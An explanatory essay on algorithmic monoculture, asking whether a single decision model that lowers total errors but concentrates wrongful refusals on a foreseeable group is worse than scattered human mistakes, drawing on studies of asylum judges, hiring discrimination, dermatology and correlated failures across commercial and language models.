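# Replacing many human judges with one model: are errors that fall on foreseeable groups worse than random mistakes?

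## What exactly is being compared?

Benefit offices, employers, lenders and courts make many similar decisions about individual people. Staff did this work for most of these institutions' history, but many institutions now hand part of it to a model, a computer program that learns from past cases how to score or sort new ones. Models are attractive for their consistency, since a fixed model applies the same rule to every case, while officials tire, take mental shortcuts and disagree with one another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, sees great promise in this for public agencies, though he grants that an algorithm can also perpetuate past discrimination.

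One model can replace thousands of human deciders, and its mistakes then replace theirs. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary, but an applicant in brown shoelaces can try the next firm, where the manager has some other quirk. If every firm screens with the same program, the applicant faces the same quirks at each one. Scholars call this *algorithmic monoculture*, meaning that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on closely similar ones. Its opposite is *polyculture*. The terms come from farming, where growing a single crop raises the risk that the whole harvest fails at once. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against drawing conclusions from the farming analogy alone.

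Replacing people with a model can change both how many decisions are wrong and who suffers from the wrong ones. It is hard to judge whether the change is acceptable when total errors fall but the remaining ones are concentrated on the same individuals, or on a group that somebody could have described before the model went live.

### Error, noise and bias

The *error rate* is the share of all decisions that are wrong, regardless of whom they affect. If an office wrongly refuses six claims in every hundred and makes no other errors, its error rate is 6%, whether the six claimants are strangers to one another or all live on one street.

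*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, uses a shooting range to explain two main kinds of error. One team's shots land close together but well off the bull's-eye, perhaps because the rifle has a bent sight. This illustrates *bias*, which is error that leans in a consistent direction, for example against one group. Another team's shots scatter all round the target. This illustrates *noise*, which is unwanted variation between judges, or within one judge, on the same case. In a study of US asylum cases assigned to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. One person's judgments also vary. When software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their two answers differed by 71% on average.

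An auditor can measure noise without knowing the right answers, by giving the same case to several people and comparing their answers. Measuring bias or the error rate requires the right answers. An agency that replaces its officers with a model can therefore show at once that noise has gone, long before anyone can show where the model's errors fall. Olivier Sibony makes a related point in McKinsey Quarterly's interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. He says that algorithms eliminate noise, but their makers may inadvertently introduce systematic bias, particularly if they train the algorithms on biased human judgments.

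Errors are *correlated* when different deciders make them on the same cases more often than chance predicts, as when two doctors who learned from the same faulty textbook miss the same disease in the same patients. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives the standard reason this matters. Pooling many forecasters' estimates cancels their errors if they err independently and without a common lean, but correlated errors accumulate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much this can weaken a majority vote among language models, the technology behind chatbots. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models had the right answer, yet a majority vote among them scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

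In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) likewise looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree most of the time by being right. Benefit claims need a different test because the only wrong answer to an entitled claimant is refusal, so any two deciders who err will give the same answer. Correlation then has to mean that they wrongly refuse the same claimants.

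### One hundred thousand claims

Suppose a benefits agency has 100,000 claimants, all entitled to the money, so every error is a wrongful refusal. Human officers refuse 10% of the claims at random, making 10,000 errors. The agency can switch to a model that refuses only 6%, making 6,000 errors. But half of the model's errors fall on a recognisable group of 5,000 people. The model refuses 60% of that group and about 3.2% of the other 95,000 claimants.

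| | Claimants | Officers' errors | Model's errors | Risk to each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 | from 10% to 60% |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 9,500 | 3,000 | from 10% to about 3.2% |
| All claimants | 100,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | from 10% to 6% on average |

In total, the model avoids 4,000 wrongful refusals, so it looks better on the bottom row alone. The rows above it show that the risk falls by about 6.8 percentage points for 95,000 people but rises by 50 points for the other 5,000. That group makes up a twentieth of the claimants but suffers half of the errors, and its members are now about 19 times as likely to be wrongly refused as other claimants.

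The net figure of 4,000 also hides changes in both directions. If the model's refusals are unrelated to the officers', both within the group and outside it, then about 9,400 people whom the officers would have refused get their money, and about 5,400 whom the officers would have paid do not. Half of those 5,400 belong to the group. So even a change that lowers the total creates new victims, and it would do so even if the errors were not concentrated in a group. When they are, the agency knows where to look for the victims.

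The example of 100,000 entitled claimants depends on an assumption that real agencies cannot make, which is that everyone is entitled. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results of a model the city built to select welfare applications for closer review. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants in the data and 13.7% of the Dutch ones, which looks like bias against foreigners. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, which looks like the opposite bias. Both calculations are correct, but they divide the same mistakes by different totals. When the groups differ in the share of members who warrant investigation, a model generally cannot make both rates equal across groups. The example avoids this problem because, when everyone is entitled,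 each group has only one error rate.

### Victims with and without names

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished an individual life from a statistical one, and Jenni and Loewenstein open their study of the difference by quoting him. An *identified victim* is a particular person known in advance to face a high risk of harm. A *statistical victim* is one of an expected number of victims whose identities nobody knows in advance. *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, by the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, illustrates both with a mine. One miner, the identified victim, is trapped and will die without a costly rescue. The same money could instead buy safety measures that cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point. Either choice saves about one life in expectation, but the life saved by the safety measures would be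 that of a statistical victim.

The officers' 10,000 victims are plainly statistical, because before the decisions every claimant faces the same 10% risk and nobody can say who will be refused. Nobody can name the model's 3,000 victims in the group either, but the agency could list 5,000 people and be right about three in five of them. According to *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis*, information about how risk differs between people determines how far the lives at stake are statistical or identified. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree, and the group falls somewhere in the middle. The definition of the bias towards identified people that Stefánsson adopts covers "persons and groups", but that wording alone cannot show that a group facing a 60% risk has the same moral standing as the man in the mine.

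A policy can be judged *ex ante*, by the risks each person faces beforehand, or *ex post*, by the harms people end up suffering. Ex post, the model wrongly refuses 6,000 people, compared with 10,000 for the officers. Ex ante, everyone faced the same risk under the officers, but under the model some people face a much higher risk than others.

### Three patterns called "systematic"

Critics often call the errors of automated decisions systematic. The word can refer to three patterns of error, and an argument about one can easily seem convincing for reasons that apply only to another.

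A person suffers a *systemic failure* when every decider they meet gives them a wrong outcome. Creel and Hellman describe a pool of 1,000 job applicants, ten of them qualified. The best available classifier finds nine of the ten but misses Juan, while another, equally accurate, finds Juan but misses Alice. If every employer uses the one that misses Juan, he can apply for years without an interview, and comparisons between men and women or between ethnic groups may show nothing wrong. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this problem in a set of models by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the models failed people independently. This ratio separates the overlap of errors from their number, so very accurate models can still score badly. The moral question in Juan's case is what being excluded everywhere does to a person's life.

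A group can fare worse even when nobody fails repeatedly. In the benefits example, each claimant meets one decider once, but the model refuses group members far more often than other people. If those refused could apply again, it would matter a great deal whether the same model decided the second time. The moral question here is whether people with equal claims are treated fairly, and it becomes a question of discrimination if the law protects the group. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, test for the two patterns separately in data on some four million job applications. Adverse impact means that a model recommends members of one racial group markedly less often than members of another. *Systemic rejection* means that every decider a person applies to turns them down, rightly or wrongly.

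Errors can also bunch in time. If a faulty software update refused every tenth claim for a week, the errors would fall on a random set of people, once each, but all at about the same time. Something close to this happened in Britain, where the tax authority, HMRC, also pays Child Benefit. In August 2025 HMRC began a large-scale search of travel records for claimants who had moved abroad, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). In a pilot, staff had checked for signs that the claimant still held a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped that check for the rollout. It opened 23,794 enquiries by October and suspended payment at the start of each. More than 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning, according to the accompanying press release, the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons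 from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

The tool was a data match and involved no AI model, but it shows what can happen when one rule is applied across a whole country. Its errors were concentrated both in one group and in time. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland and over the land border looked, in the records, as if they might never have returned, so the suspensions hit Northern Ireland residents particularly hard. Because the errors came close together, it was also unclear whether the agency could put things right for thousands of families at once. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout. But a failure on this scale is hard to miss, whereas thousands of scattered mistakes by individual officers might never have prompted a correction. HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the trouble starting to show.

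The comparison with a failed harvest fits this last pattern best, since it is about sudden shocks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that monoculture can do damage without any shock. Even if an algorithm is more accurate for each firm alone, the firms' decisions as a whole can get worse when all of them adopt it. Their result concerns the overall quality of the decisions, not who bears the errors.

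### Facts and values

The benefits example assumes that officers err at random, so every claimant runs the same risk, that the model concentrates its errors on one group, and that someone could have named that group in advance. An actual agency would have to find out whether each of these is true.

The evidence on human error is mixed. When Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of 83,000 applications sent to 108 large US firms, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. But firms that decide independently can still be biased. Lighthouse Reports found bias among Amsterdam's caseworkers, who wrongly investigated women more often than men and, apparently, Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. The city's first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The city corrected for this, but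 on live applications the new version wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. An agency that uses test data to predict which group a model will wrongly flag more often may therefore name the wrong group.

Other premises are moral, and no audit could settle them. They include whether a wrongful refusal counts the same whoever suffers it, whether a small reduction in risk for 95,000 people can make up for a large increase for 5,000, and whether an agency owes more to people whose trouble it can foresee. Stefánsson thinks that a gain in someone's chance of survival matters more when that chance is low, which is a reason to rescue the trapped miner. Other philosophers hold that only the expected number of lives saved matters. The two sides could disagree about the model even if they agreed on every figure in the table above.

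Whether there is a moral problem to argue about can still depend on the facts. Suppose the officers' 10,000 errors had never been random, and the officers, like the model, had refused the group 60% of the time. Then 3,000 of their errors fell on the group and 7,000 on everyone else, a risk of about 7.4% for each person outside it. Switching to the model would leave the group's risk unchanged and cut everyone else's by more than half. The group would still have a serious complaint, but that complaint would predate the model, and the switch would not make anyone worse off to benefit others.

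## Are human mistakes really random and independent?

If the officers in the benefits example err at random, every claimant faces the same 10% risk, and knowing that one officer got a claimant's case wrong doesn't help predict whether another officer would. Research on judges, employers and doctors casts doubt on both assumptions. Chance affects human decisions more than managers expect, but many decision-makers also share prejudices and blind spots.

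### The luck of the draw

One asylum judge in Miami granted 5% of claims from Colombians, while another in the same building granted 88%. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) takes these figures from government records of about 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges. A judge who grants few claims may have had weaker ones to decide, so the study kept to 15 countries that produce many successful applicants. It compared judges who had each decided at least 100 of these cases with colleagues in the same court, where clerks assign nearly all cases at random, then repeated the comparison for one nationality at a time. Over hundreds of cases, random assignment should give every judge a similar mix of strong and weak claims, so a very large gap between two judges has to come from the judges.

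Of about 74 judges in New York, Los Angeles and Miami, 32% had grant rates more than 50% above or below their own court's average. The New York average was 52%, but individual judges' rates ranged from 6% to 91%. One judge granted 11% of these claims in New York and 6% after moving to Miami.

Grant rates don't measure errors, and Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that an unusually generous judge may be the one who decides correctly. But if each case has one right answer and the two Miami judges had equally strong cases, their grant rates imply a minimum amount of error. If only 5% of the applicants deserved asylum, the generous judge was wrong at least 83% of the time, and if 88% deserved it, the harsh judge was wrong at least that often. For any share in between, their error rates add up to at least 83 percentage points, an average of at least 41.5% each. We can't tell from the records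 how many of those errors were wrongful refusals.

Asylum judges each decide different cases, but a company can have several employees judge the same one. *How noisy is your company*, published by strategy+business, describes such a test at an insurer. Underwriters' prices for identical policies had a median difference of 55%, and claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims had a median difference of 43%. Asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments, 828 senior executives gave a median answer of 10%. Criminal sentences also vary from judge to judge. In a study described in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book of that name, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

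According to the trade publication Insurance Thought Leadership, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that high and low judgments do not balance out. If one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another $16,700 for the same risk, the insurer may be making two mistakes, undercharging one customer and driving another away. Likewise, wrongly paying one benefit claim does not help the person whose claim the office wrongly refused.

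Noise can spread the harm over many people. Suppose half of the benefits agency's officers refuse 2% of entitled claimants and the other half refuse 18%. The harsh half makes 9,000 of the 10,000 errors, but an entitled claimant who is assigned an officer at random still faces a 10% risk of refusal. If everyone applied a second time and drew a new officer at random, only 1% would be refused twice. A fixed model gives the same answer to the same application, so all of the 6% it refused the first time would be refused again.

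This evening-out works only among people in the same draw. Chinese applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta's immigration court and 76% in Orlando's, 400 miles to the south. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the applicants, though Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason why Orlando should attract a much higher proportion of genuine ones. If the courts differ, then even without a model, people who live near Atlanta are a *foreseeable subgroup*, a group that somebody could describe in advance and whose members face a higher chance of error than others.

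### Why an equal chance can still be unfair

A lottery is a reasonable way to share out something scarce, such as one donated kidney between two equally sick patients. But asylum and benefits are supposed to go to everyone who qualifies, so a random draw only decides who will suffer a mistake. This weakens the defense that the human system is fair because a random draw treats everyone alike.

The complaint in *Refugee Roulette* is about the rule of law. In 1940, US Attorney General Robert Jackson told Congress that it was repugnant to justice for a judgment to depend on the personality of the judge who happened to get the case. Someone who loses for that reason has been treated worse than a person with the same claim before a different judge, and having had equal chances before the cases were assigned does not make up for it. This objection would hold even if the court made few errors overall.

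Applicants' chances also stop being equal early in the process. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues argue that the most important moment in many asylum cases is when a clerk assigns the application to a judge. From then on, a Colombian applicant before the harshest Miami judge faces a risk of denial that her lawyer can look up. Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, used machine learning to predict judges' decisions, and they regard predictability as a possible injustice in its own right. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million asylum decisions, similarly proposes that if an analyst can predict the outcome before the judge has heard the case, factors other than its merits may be driving the result.

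After the assignment, the applicant is in much the same position as a claimant from the group that the benefits model refuses 60% of the time, because someone could foresee the risk in both cases. But the applicant's risk comes from bad luck, and a new assignment might remove it, whereas the claimant's comes from a characteristic that would put her at risk in any office using the model.

People who agree that the asylum lottery is unfair can still disagree about how to fix it. The Stanford Law Review asked the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky to consider the policy implications of *Refugee Roulette*, and he warned against drastic responses, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, an analysis of later court records by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, found that the differences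 between judges had grown.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Noise is only part of human error. In the United States, bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail, based on a prediction of what they would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used these decisions to test whether machine learning could improve on human judgment. The comparison is difficult because the judges' choices determined which outcomes could be observed. Researchers can see whether a released defendant committed a crime but not what a jailed one would have done, so they cannot simply score the algorithm on every past case.

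Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, cites it as evidence that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. Noise alone would produce some of these errors, since a lenient judge releases people whom a harsh one would jail. But he also describes the decisions as systematically mistaken in ways that someone could have better identified beforehand. To that extent the errors were not random. If a defendant's file tends to mislead judges, drawing a different judge will not help her much.

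### A prejudice that employers share

Bias against a group is the best-known error of this kind, and it can be tested unusually cleanly in hiring. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county, so that differences between individual managers and branches would average out and reveal company-wide patterns. Each vacancy received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair.

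Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The penalty varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Discrimination had a Gini coefficient of about 0.4, where 0 means that all companies discriminate equally and 1 means that one company accounts for all the discrimination. Income among American households is roughly as concentrated. The economists identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expected no more than about one of them to be a false positive.

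This unevenness gives applicants some protection, because they can apply elsewhere. But the companies' racial biases all seem to lean the same way. Kline and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that all 108 companies either favoured white names over Black names or treated them equally. If that is right, no company favoured Black applicants to offset what they lost at the others. By contrast, employers contacted men and women equally often on average, but individual companies varied even more on gender than on race, with some preferring men and others women. A woman who applies widely can therefore expect to lose at some companies and gain at others.

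Companies that called applicants from fewer phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting, had much smaller racial gaps in callbacks. This is only a correlation, but it goes against the idea that spreading decisions among many managers protects minorities. The gaps also varied little with the outside firms that ran the companies' hiring websites, so screening software probably did not cause the differences between companies.

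### Independent decisions, unequal risks

Bommasani and colleagues later used the same applications to test whether employers' decisions were independent. They used each employer's rejection rate to calculate the *baseline of independence*, which is the share of applicants that every employer would reject if the outcomes were statistically independent. If one employer rejects 80% of applicants and another 70%, for example, the baseline for rejection by both is 56%. The observed figures fitted the baseline closely (chi-squared = 20.05, p = 0.69). If employers did decide independently, chance would produce a mismatch at least this big 69% of the time. Applicants screened by a single hiring vendor, by contrast, were rejected everywhere more often than the baseline predicts.

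Employers who share a prejudice can still pass a test of independence. If white applicants have a 25% chance of hearing from each employer, Black applicants have a 23% chance, and each person applies to ten employers who decide separately, about 5.6% of white applicants and 7.3% of Black applicants will hear from nobody. A gap of two points at each employer therefore makes Black applicants 30% more likely to hear from nobody. Yet if the two groups are the same size, the overall share who hear from nobody is 6.48%, compared with 6.43% if everyone had a 24% chance. Hardly any test could detect that difference. A good fit with the baseline can rule out large overlaps in who gets rejected, but not a modest bias that every employer shares.

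The re-analysis also relied on data that were likely to look independent. Kline and colleagues generally did not send exactly the same résumé to more than one vacancy, so Bommasani and colleagues grouped similar résumés and counted each group as one person. Résumés in a group matched on name, race, gender, age bracket and a few other traits under study, such as club memberships and pronouns, but could have different home addresses. The experimenters had chosen the remaining details to make all the résumés equally appealing. Among real applicants, someone with a patchy work history will put off one employer after another, and such differences in appeal are probably a major reason why real employers reject the same people. The experiment had removed most of these differences in advance. Some of the employers also probably used screening software, so this was not purely a study of human judgment.

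### When the case itself is hard

Comparing doctors who examine the same patients is a more direct test. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) is mainly an audit of commercial AI systems, but it also compares two dermatologists with two AI models. All four judged whether skin lesions in 656 photographs were malignant or benign, and their answers were checked against biopsies. The study measured *outcome homogenization*, the extent to which the same people get the same outcome from every decider. The two models tended to be right or wrong together more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the two dermatologists exceeded that baseline by even more.

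Deciders' errors can coincide more often than independence predicts even without contact or prejudice, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of the benefit claims are complicated, and officers wrongly refuse 40% of those but only 2.5% of the simple ones. The overall error rate is still 10%, but two officers working separately would both refuse the same entitled claimant 3.25% of the time, more than three times the 1% that independence predicts. A claimant with a complicated case gains much less from a second opinion than the overall error rate suggests.

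Toups and colleagues found some support for this explanation. The models' errors overlapped no more than chance predicts on images that both dermatologists had judged correctly, but the models still tended to fail together on images that both had got wrong. However, difficulty cannot fully explain the shared errors, because an image that is easy for a person may be hard for every model trained on similar data.

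The dermatologists' failures overlapped more than the models' did, but the models' shared failures varied with skin tone, a pattern that anyone could have anticipated. The rate at which both models failed was 8.2% above the baseline for the darkest skin and 1.5% below it for the lightest. The dermatologists' overlap showed no significant variation with skin tone. Dark-skinned patients were not necessarily safer with the doctors, whose outcomes were more homogeneous than the models' in every skin-tone category, and both doctors and models were least accurate on dark skin. The comparison covered only two doctors, two models and a few hundred images, so it shows that this pattern can occur but not how often.

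### When every judge gets the same advice

Many institutions keep their human decision-makers but give them all the same model to consult. How independent their judgments remain depends on how closely they follow it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which pathologists used a model to distinguish types of liver cancer. Their accuracy rose when the model was right and fell when it was wrong, so their mistakes came to resemble the model's. The economist Alex Albright studied actual bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013 and found that judges who already had algorithmic risk predictions changed their decisions when a recommendation was added.

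Shared advice can also move judges in different directions for different groups. In another experiment in the same checklist, judges read descriptions of defendants, and some also saw an estimate of how likely the defendant was to reoffend. The estimate lowered the probability of jail for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. The disparity arose from how people used the software's output, so an audit of the software alone would have missed it.

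These studies predate today's chatbots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* is the most direct recent test, and compares people's and language models' forecasts of whether various events would happen. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means an identical pattern. The correlation among three models from rival companies averaged 0.77. If every two forecasters in a crowd have an error correlation of *r*, and their errors are of similar size, pooling any number of their forecasts does no better than pooling 1/*r* independent ones. That limit is five independent forecasts at a correlation of 0.2 and about 1.3 at 0.77.

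Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested whether people were absorbing language models' errors, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did move towards the models' answers. But that was also the direction of the correct answers, and once Spiro adjusted for the crowd's progress towards those, the remaining shift towards the models' answers was too small to distinguish from zero.

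That is weak evidence of lasting independence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It measured the crowd's opinion for the second time at the first forecast after 1 February 2023, barely two months after the launch, when few people can have been in the habit of consulting a chatbot. The Metaculus crowd was also far more accurate than the models in the study, so its members had good reason to ignore them. But a busy benefits officer would have good reason to follow a model that makes fewer mistakes than she does.

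Workload matters a great deal. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on smaller applicant pools, in which recruiters still shortlisted 18% to 31% of the people a ranking had put in the bottom half. But the positions in their own data drew about 2,400 applications each, too many for anyone to read, and the researchers assume that an applicant the model does not recommend is in effect rejected.

Even if people relied on the model only part of the time, their decisions would reproduce much of its error pattern. Suppose the benefits officers follow the model half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, with their usual 10% error. Total errors fall from 10,000 to 8,000, but the risk to the group of 5,000 rises from 10% to 35%. A member of that group who applies twice, to two different officers, has about an 18% chance of being wrongly refused both times, compared with 1% when the officers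 are unaided.

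## How often do different models fail the same people?

Officers who consult the same model share its mistakes. An institution can avoid this by buying a different model from the one its neighbours use, but only if the two models make different mistakes, as the two equally accurate hiring programs did when one missed Juan and the other missed Alice. Error rates alone can't show whether two models fail the same people.

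To measure how often deciders fail the same people, researchers record outcomes in a *failure matrix*, a table with a row for each person and a column for each decider. A cell is 1 if the decider judged that person wrongly and 0 if not. The average of a column is that decider's error rate. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure, and the *systemic failure rate* is the share of such rows.

Researchers compare this rate with the rate expected if the deciders erred independently, which is the product of their error rates. If they did, the number of deciders that fail a person would follow a Poisson-binomial distribution, which also gives the chance that only some of them fail, or none. *Picking on the Same Person* divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the expected rate. A ratio of 1 means that failures overlap as much as chance predicts, and a higher ratio means that they fall on the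 same people more often than chance predicts.

### Three decisions for each claimant

Suppose each of the 100,000 entitled claimants in the benefits example now needs three decisions, perhaps for three different payments. The officers still make independent errors 10% of the time. The model receives the same facts each time and gives the same answer.

| Wrongful refusals per person | Independent officers | Model that repeats itself |
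|---|---|---|
| None | 72,900 people | 94,000 people |
| One | 24,300 | 0 |
| Two | 2,700 | 0 |
| Three | 100 | 6,000 |
| Total errors | 30,000 | 18,000 |

The model makes 12,000 fewer errors than the officers, and the number of people who suffer at least one error falls from 27,100 to 6,000. But the number who suffer an error all three times rises from 100 to 6,000. If the model's decisions were independent, its 6% error rate would lead to about 22 such cases. The ratio of actual to expected cases is therefore about 278 for the model, compared with exactly 1 for the officers. In the group of 5,000 for whom the model works badly, the number refused every time rises from 5 to 3,000.

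Belonging to that group explains only part of the overlap. *Picking on the Same Person* also gives a group version of the ratio, which uses each group's own error rates and treats failures as independent within the group. If the model refused each group member 60% of the time but decided afresh on each application, it would refuse about 1,080 of them all three times, along with about three people outside the group, and the ratio would be about 50. The remaining 4,900 or so systemic failures arise because the model gives the same person the same answer each time.

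### Do shared components cause shared failures?

Different models could still fail the same people if they share components such as training data or an underlying model. The *component-sharing hypothesis* in *Picking on the Same Person* predicts more systemic failures when deciders' systems share components in this way.

The first experiments, in 2022, used public German loan data and US census data. With the census data, three models predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. In one version, all three models learned from records of the same people, and in the other, each learned from different people in the same dataset. Error rates were almost identical in the two versions, but the models that shared training records generally failed the same individuals more often, which an audit of accuracy alone would have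 missed.

The effect was inconsistent. So few people failed everywhere that a handful of cases could change the ratio, and in some comparisons the models with separate records overlapped as much or more. The ratio was clearly higher for individuals than when the researchers grouped people by race, where it was close to 1, so a conventional check for racial disparities would have shown little of the overlap.

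Experiments with *foundation models*, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, went partly against the hypothesis. The researchers built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They built some on CLIP, an existing image model, and trained others from scratch on the celebrity photographs alone. Failures overlapped most among the models trained from scratch, although the hypothesis predicts more overlap among the models built on CLIP, which shared more. The researchers suspected that the models trained from scratch had picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid them. Among the models built on CLIP, those that left it unchanged and added only a simple classifier had more overlapping failures than those that adjusted all of it, as the hypothesis predicts.

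Building models on a common foundation therefore doesn't always make them fail more of the same people, and separately trained models can still overlap in whom they fail. These were small, controlled experiments, and no institution used the models to make decisions about people.

### Commercial systems, 2020 to 2022

Toups and colleagues used records of nine commercial systems from vendors including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three systems for each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and naming the emotion on a face. On all 11 test sets, the three competing systems failed together more often than the baseline predicts. The figures for five of these sets show how much the ratio can vary. The expected rates come from multiplying the published error rates, and the ratios are calculated from those expected rates.

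| Test set | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3.0 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 4.9 |
| Facial expressions (AFNET) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 5.6 |
| Chinese customer reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |
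| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 |

The ratio is very large for spoken commands mainly because three accurate systems would almost never fail together by chance. The three can't all fail more often than the most accurate one fails, which is 1.9% of the time. Their systemic failure rate is 1.0%, or 53% of that limit. For facial expressions, the ratio is only 5.6, but the systemic failure rate is about one case in six, or 64% of its limit. A higher ratio therefore doesn't mean that systemic failures are more common.

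The limit also shows how little a second or third system may help, especially for people whom the most accurate system fails. When the most accurate of three systems misheard a recording of a spoken digit, both others misheard it too 59% of the time, compared with 27% when the least accurate system misheard one.

Better products also did little for people whom every system failed. Toups and colleagues looked at every time a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, 27% of the errors that the system could have corrected were on cases that both of its competitors also got wrong. Only about 10% of the errors it did correct were on such cases. Amazon's system for judging text reduced its error rate on the Chinese reviews by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. It corrected its errors on 78 reviews that both competitors had got wrong, but made new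 errors on 78 others that they had also got wrong, so the number of systemic failures did not fall.

These test sets consist of recordings, photographs and texts, so the results show how often every model fails on the same *input*, not the same person. Someone whose voice was recorded badly one day might have no trouble the next. But if three benefits agencies bought different models with 6% error each, and half of each model's errors fell on people whom all three failed, then all three would fail 3,000 of the 100,000 claimants. If the errors were independent, all three would fail about 22.

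### Hundreds of language models

Language models can make many more kinds of judgment, and there are far more of them to choose from. Kim and colleagues compared over 350, using answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford University's Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. Most questions on the other leaderboard, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, had ten options. There, models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

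Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers adjusted for company and design. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. If this pattern holds as models improve, buyers who each choose the most accurate model available will make fewer errors but more similar ones.

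Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market, using 20 language models to score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In each simulated market, all the firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If all 20 firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants would have got no interview. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. If each firm had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Limiting the firms to one company's models, or to the newest model from each company, only slightly increased the share of applicants who got no interview.

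The 20% figure measures systemic rejection, and some of these people may have been unsuited to the job. Careful human recruiters would also agree about many of them, so random ranking is a weak baseline. The first simulation also let firms interview the same favourites without having to fill their posts. In a second version, 30 firms each had one post to fill. Applicants who found work under a shared model tended to get jobs they preferred, because the favourites could choose among many offers. But applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find a job when all the firms used the same model, compared with about seven times as likely when they ranked people at random.

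### Newer models, larger panels

Shared failures have persisted through several generations of models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). In a smaller programming test, all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63 problems (7.9%).

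By contrast, every multiple-choice science question was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, all the models failed on 10 (12.7%). When dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make systemic failure look rarer than it is.

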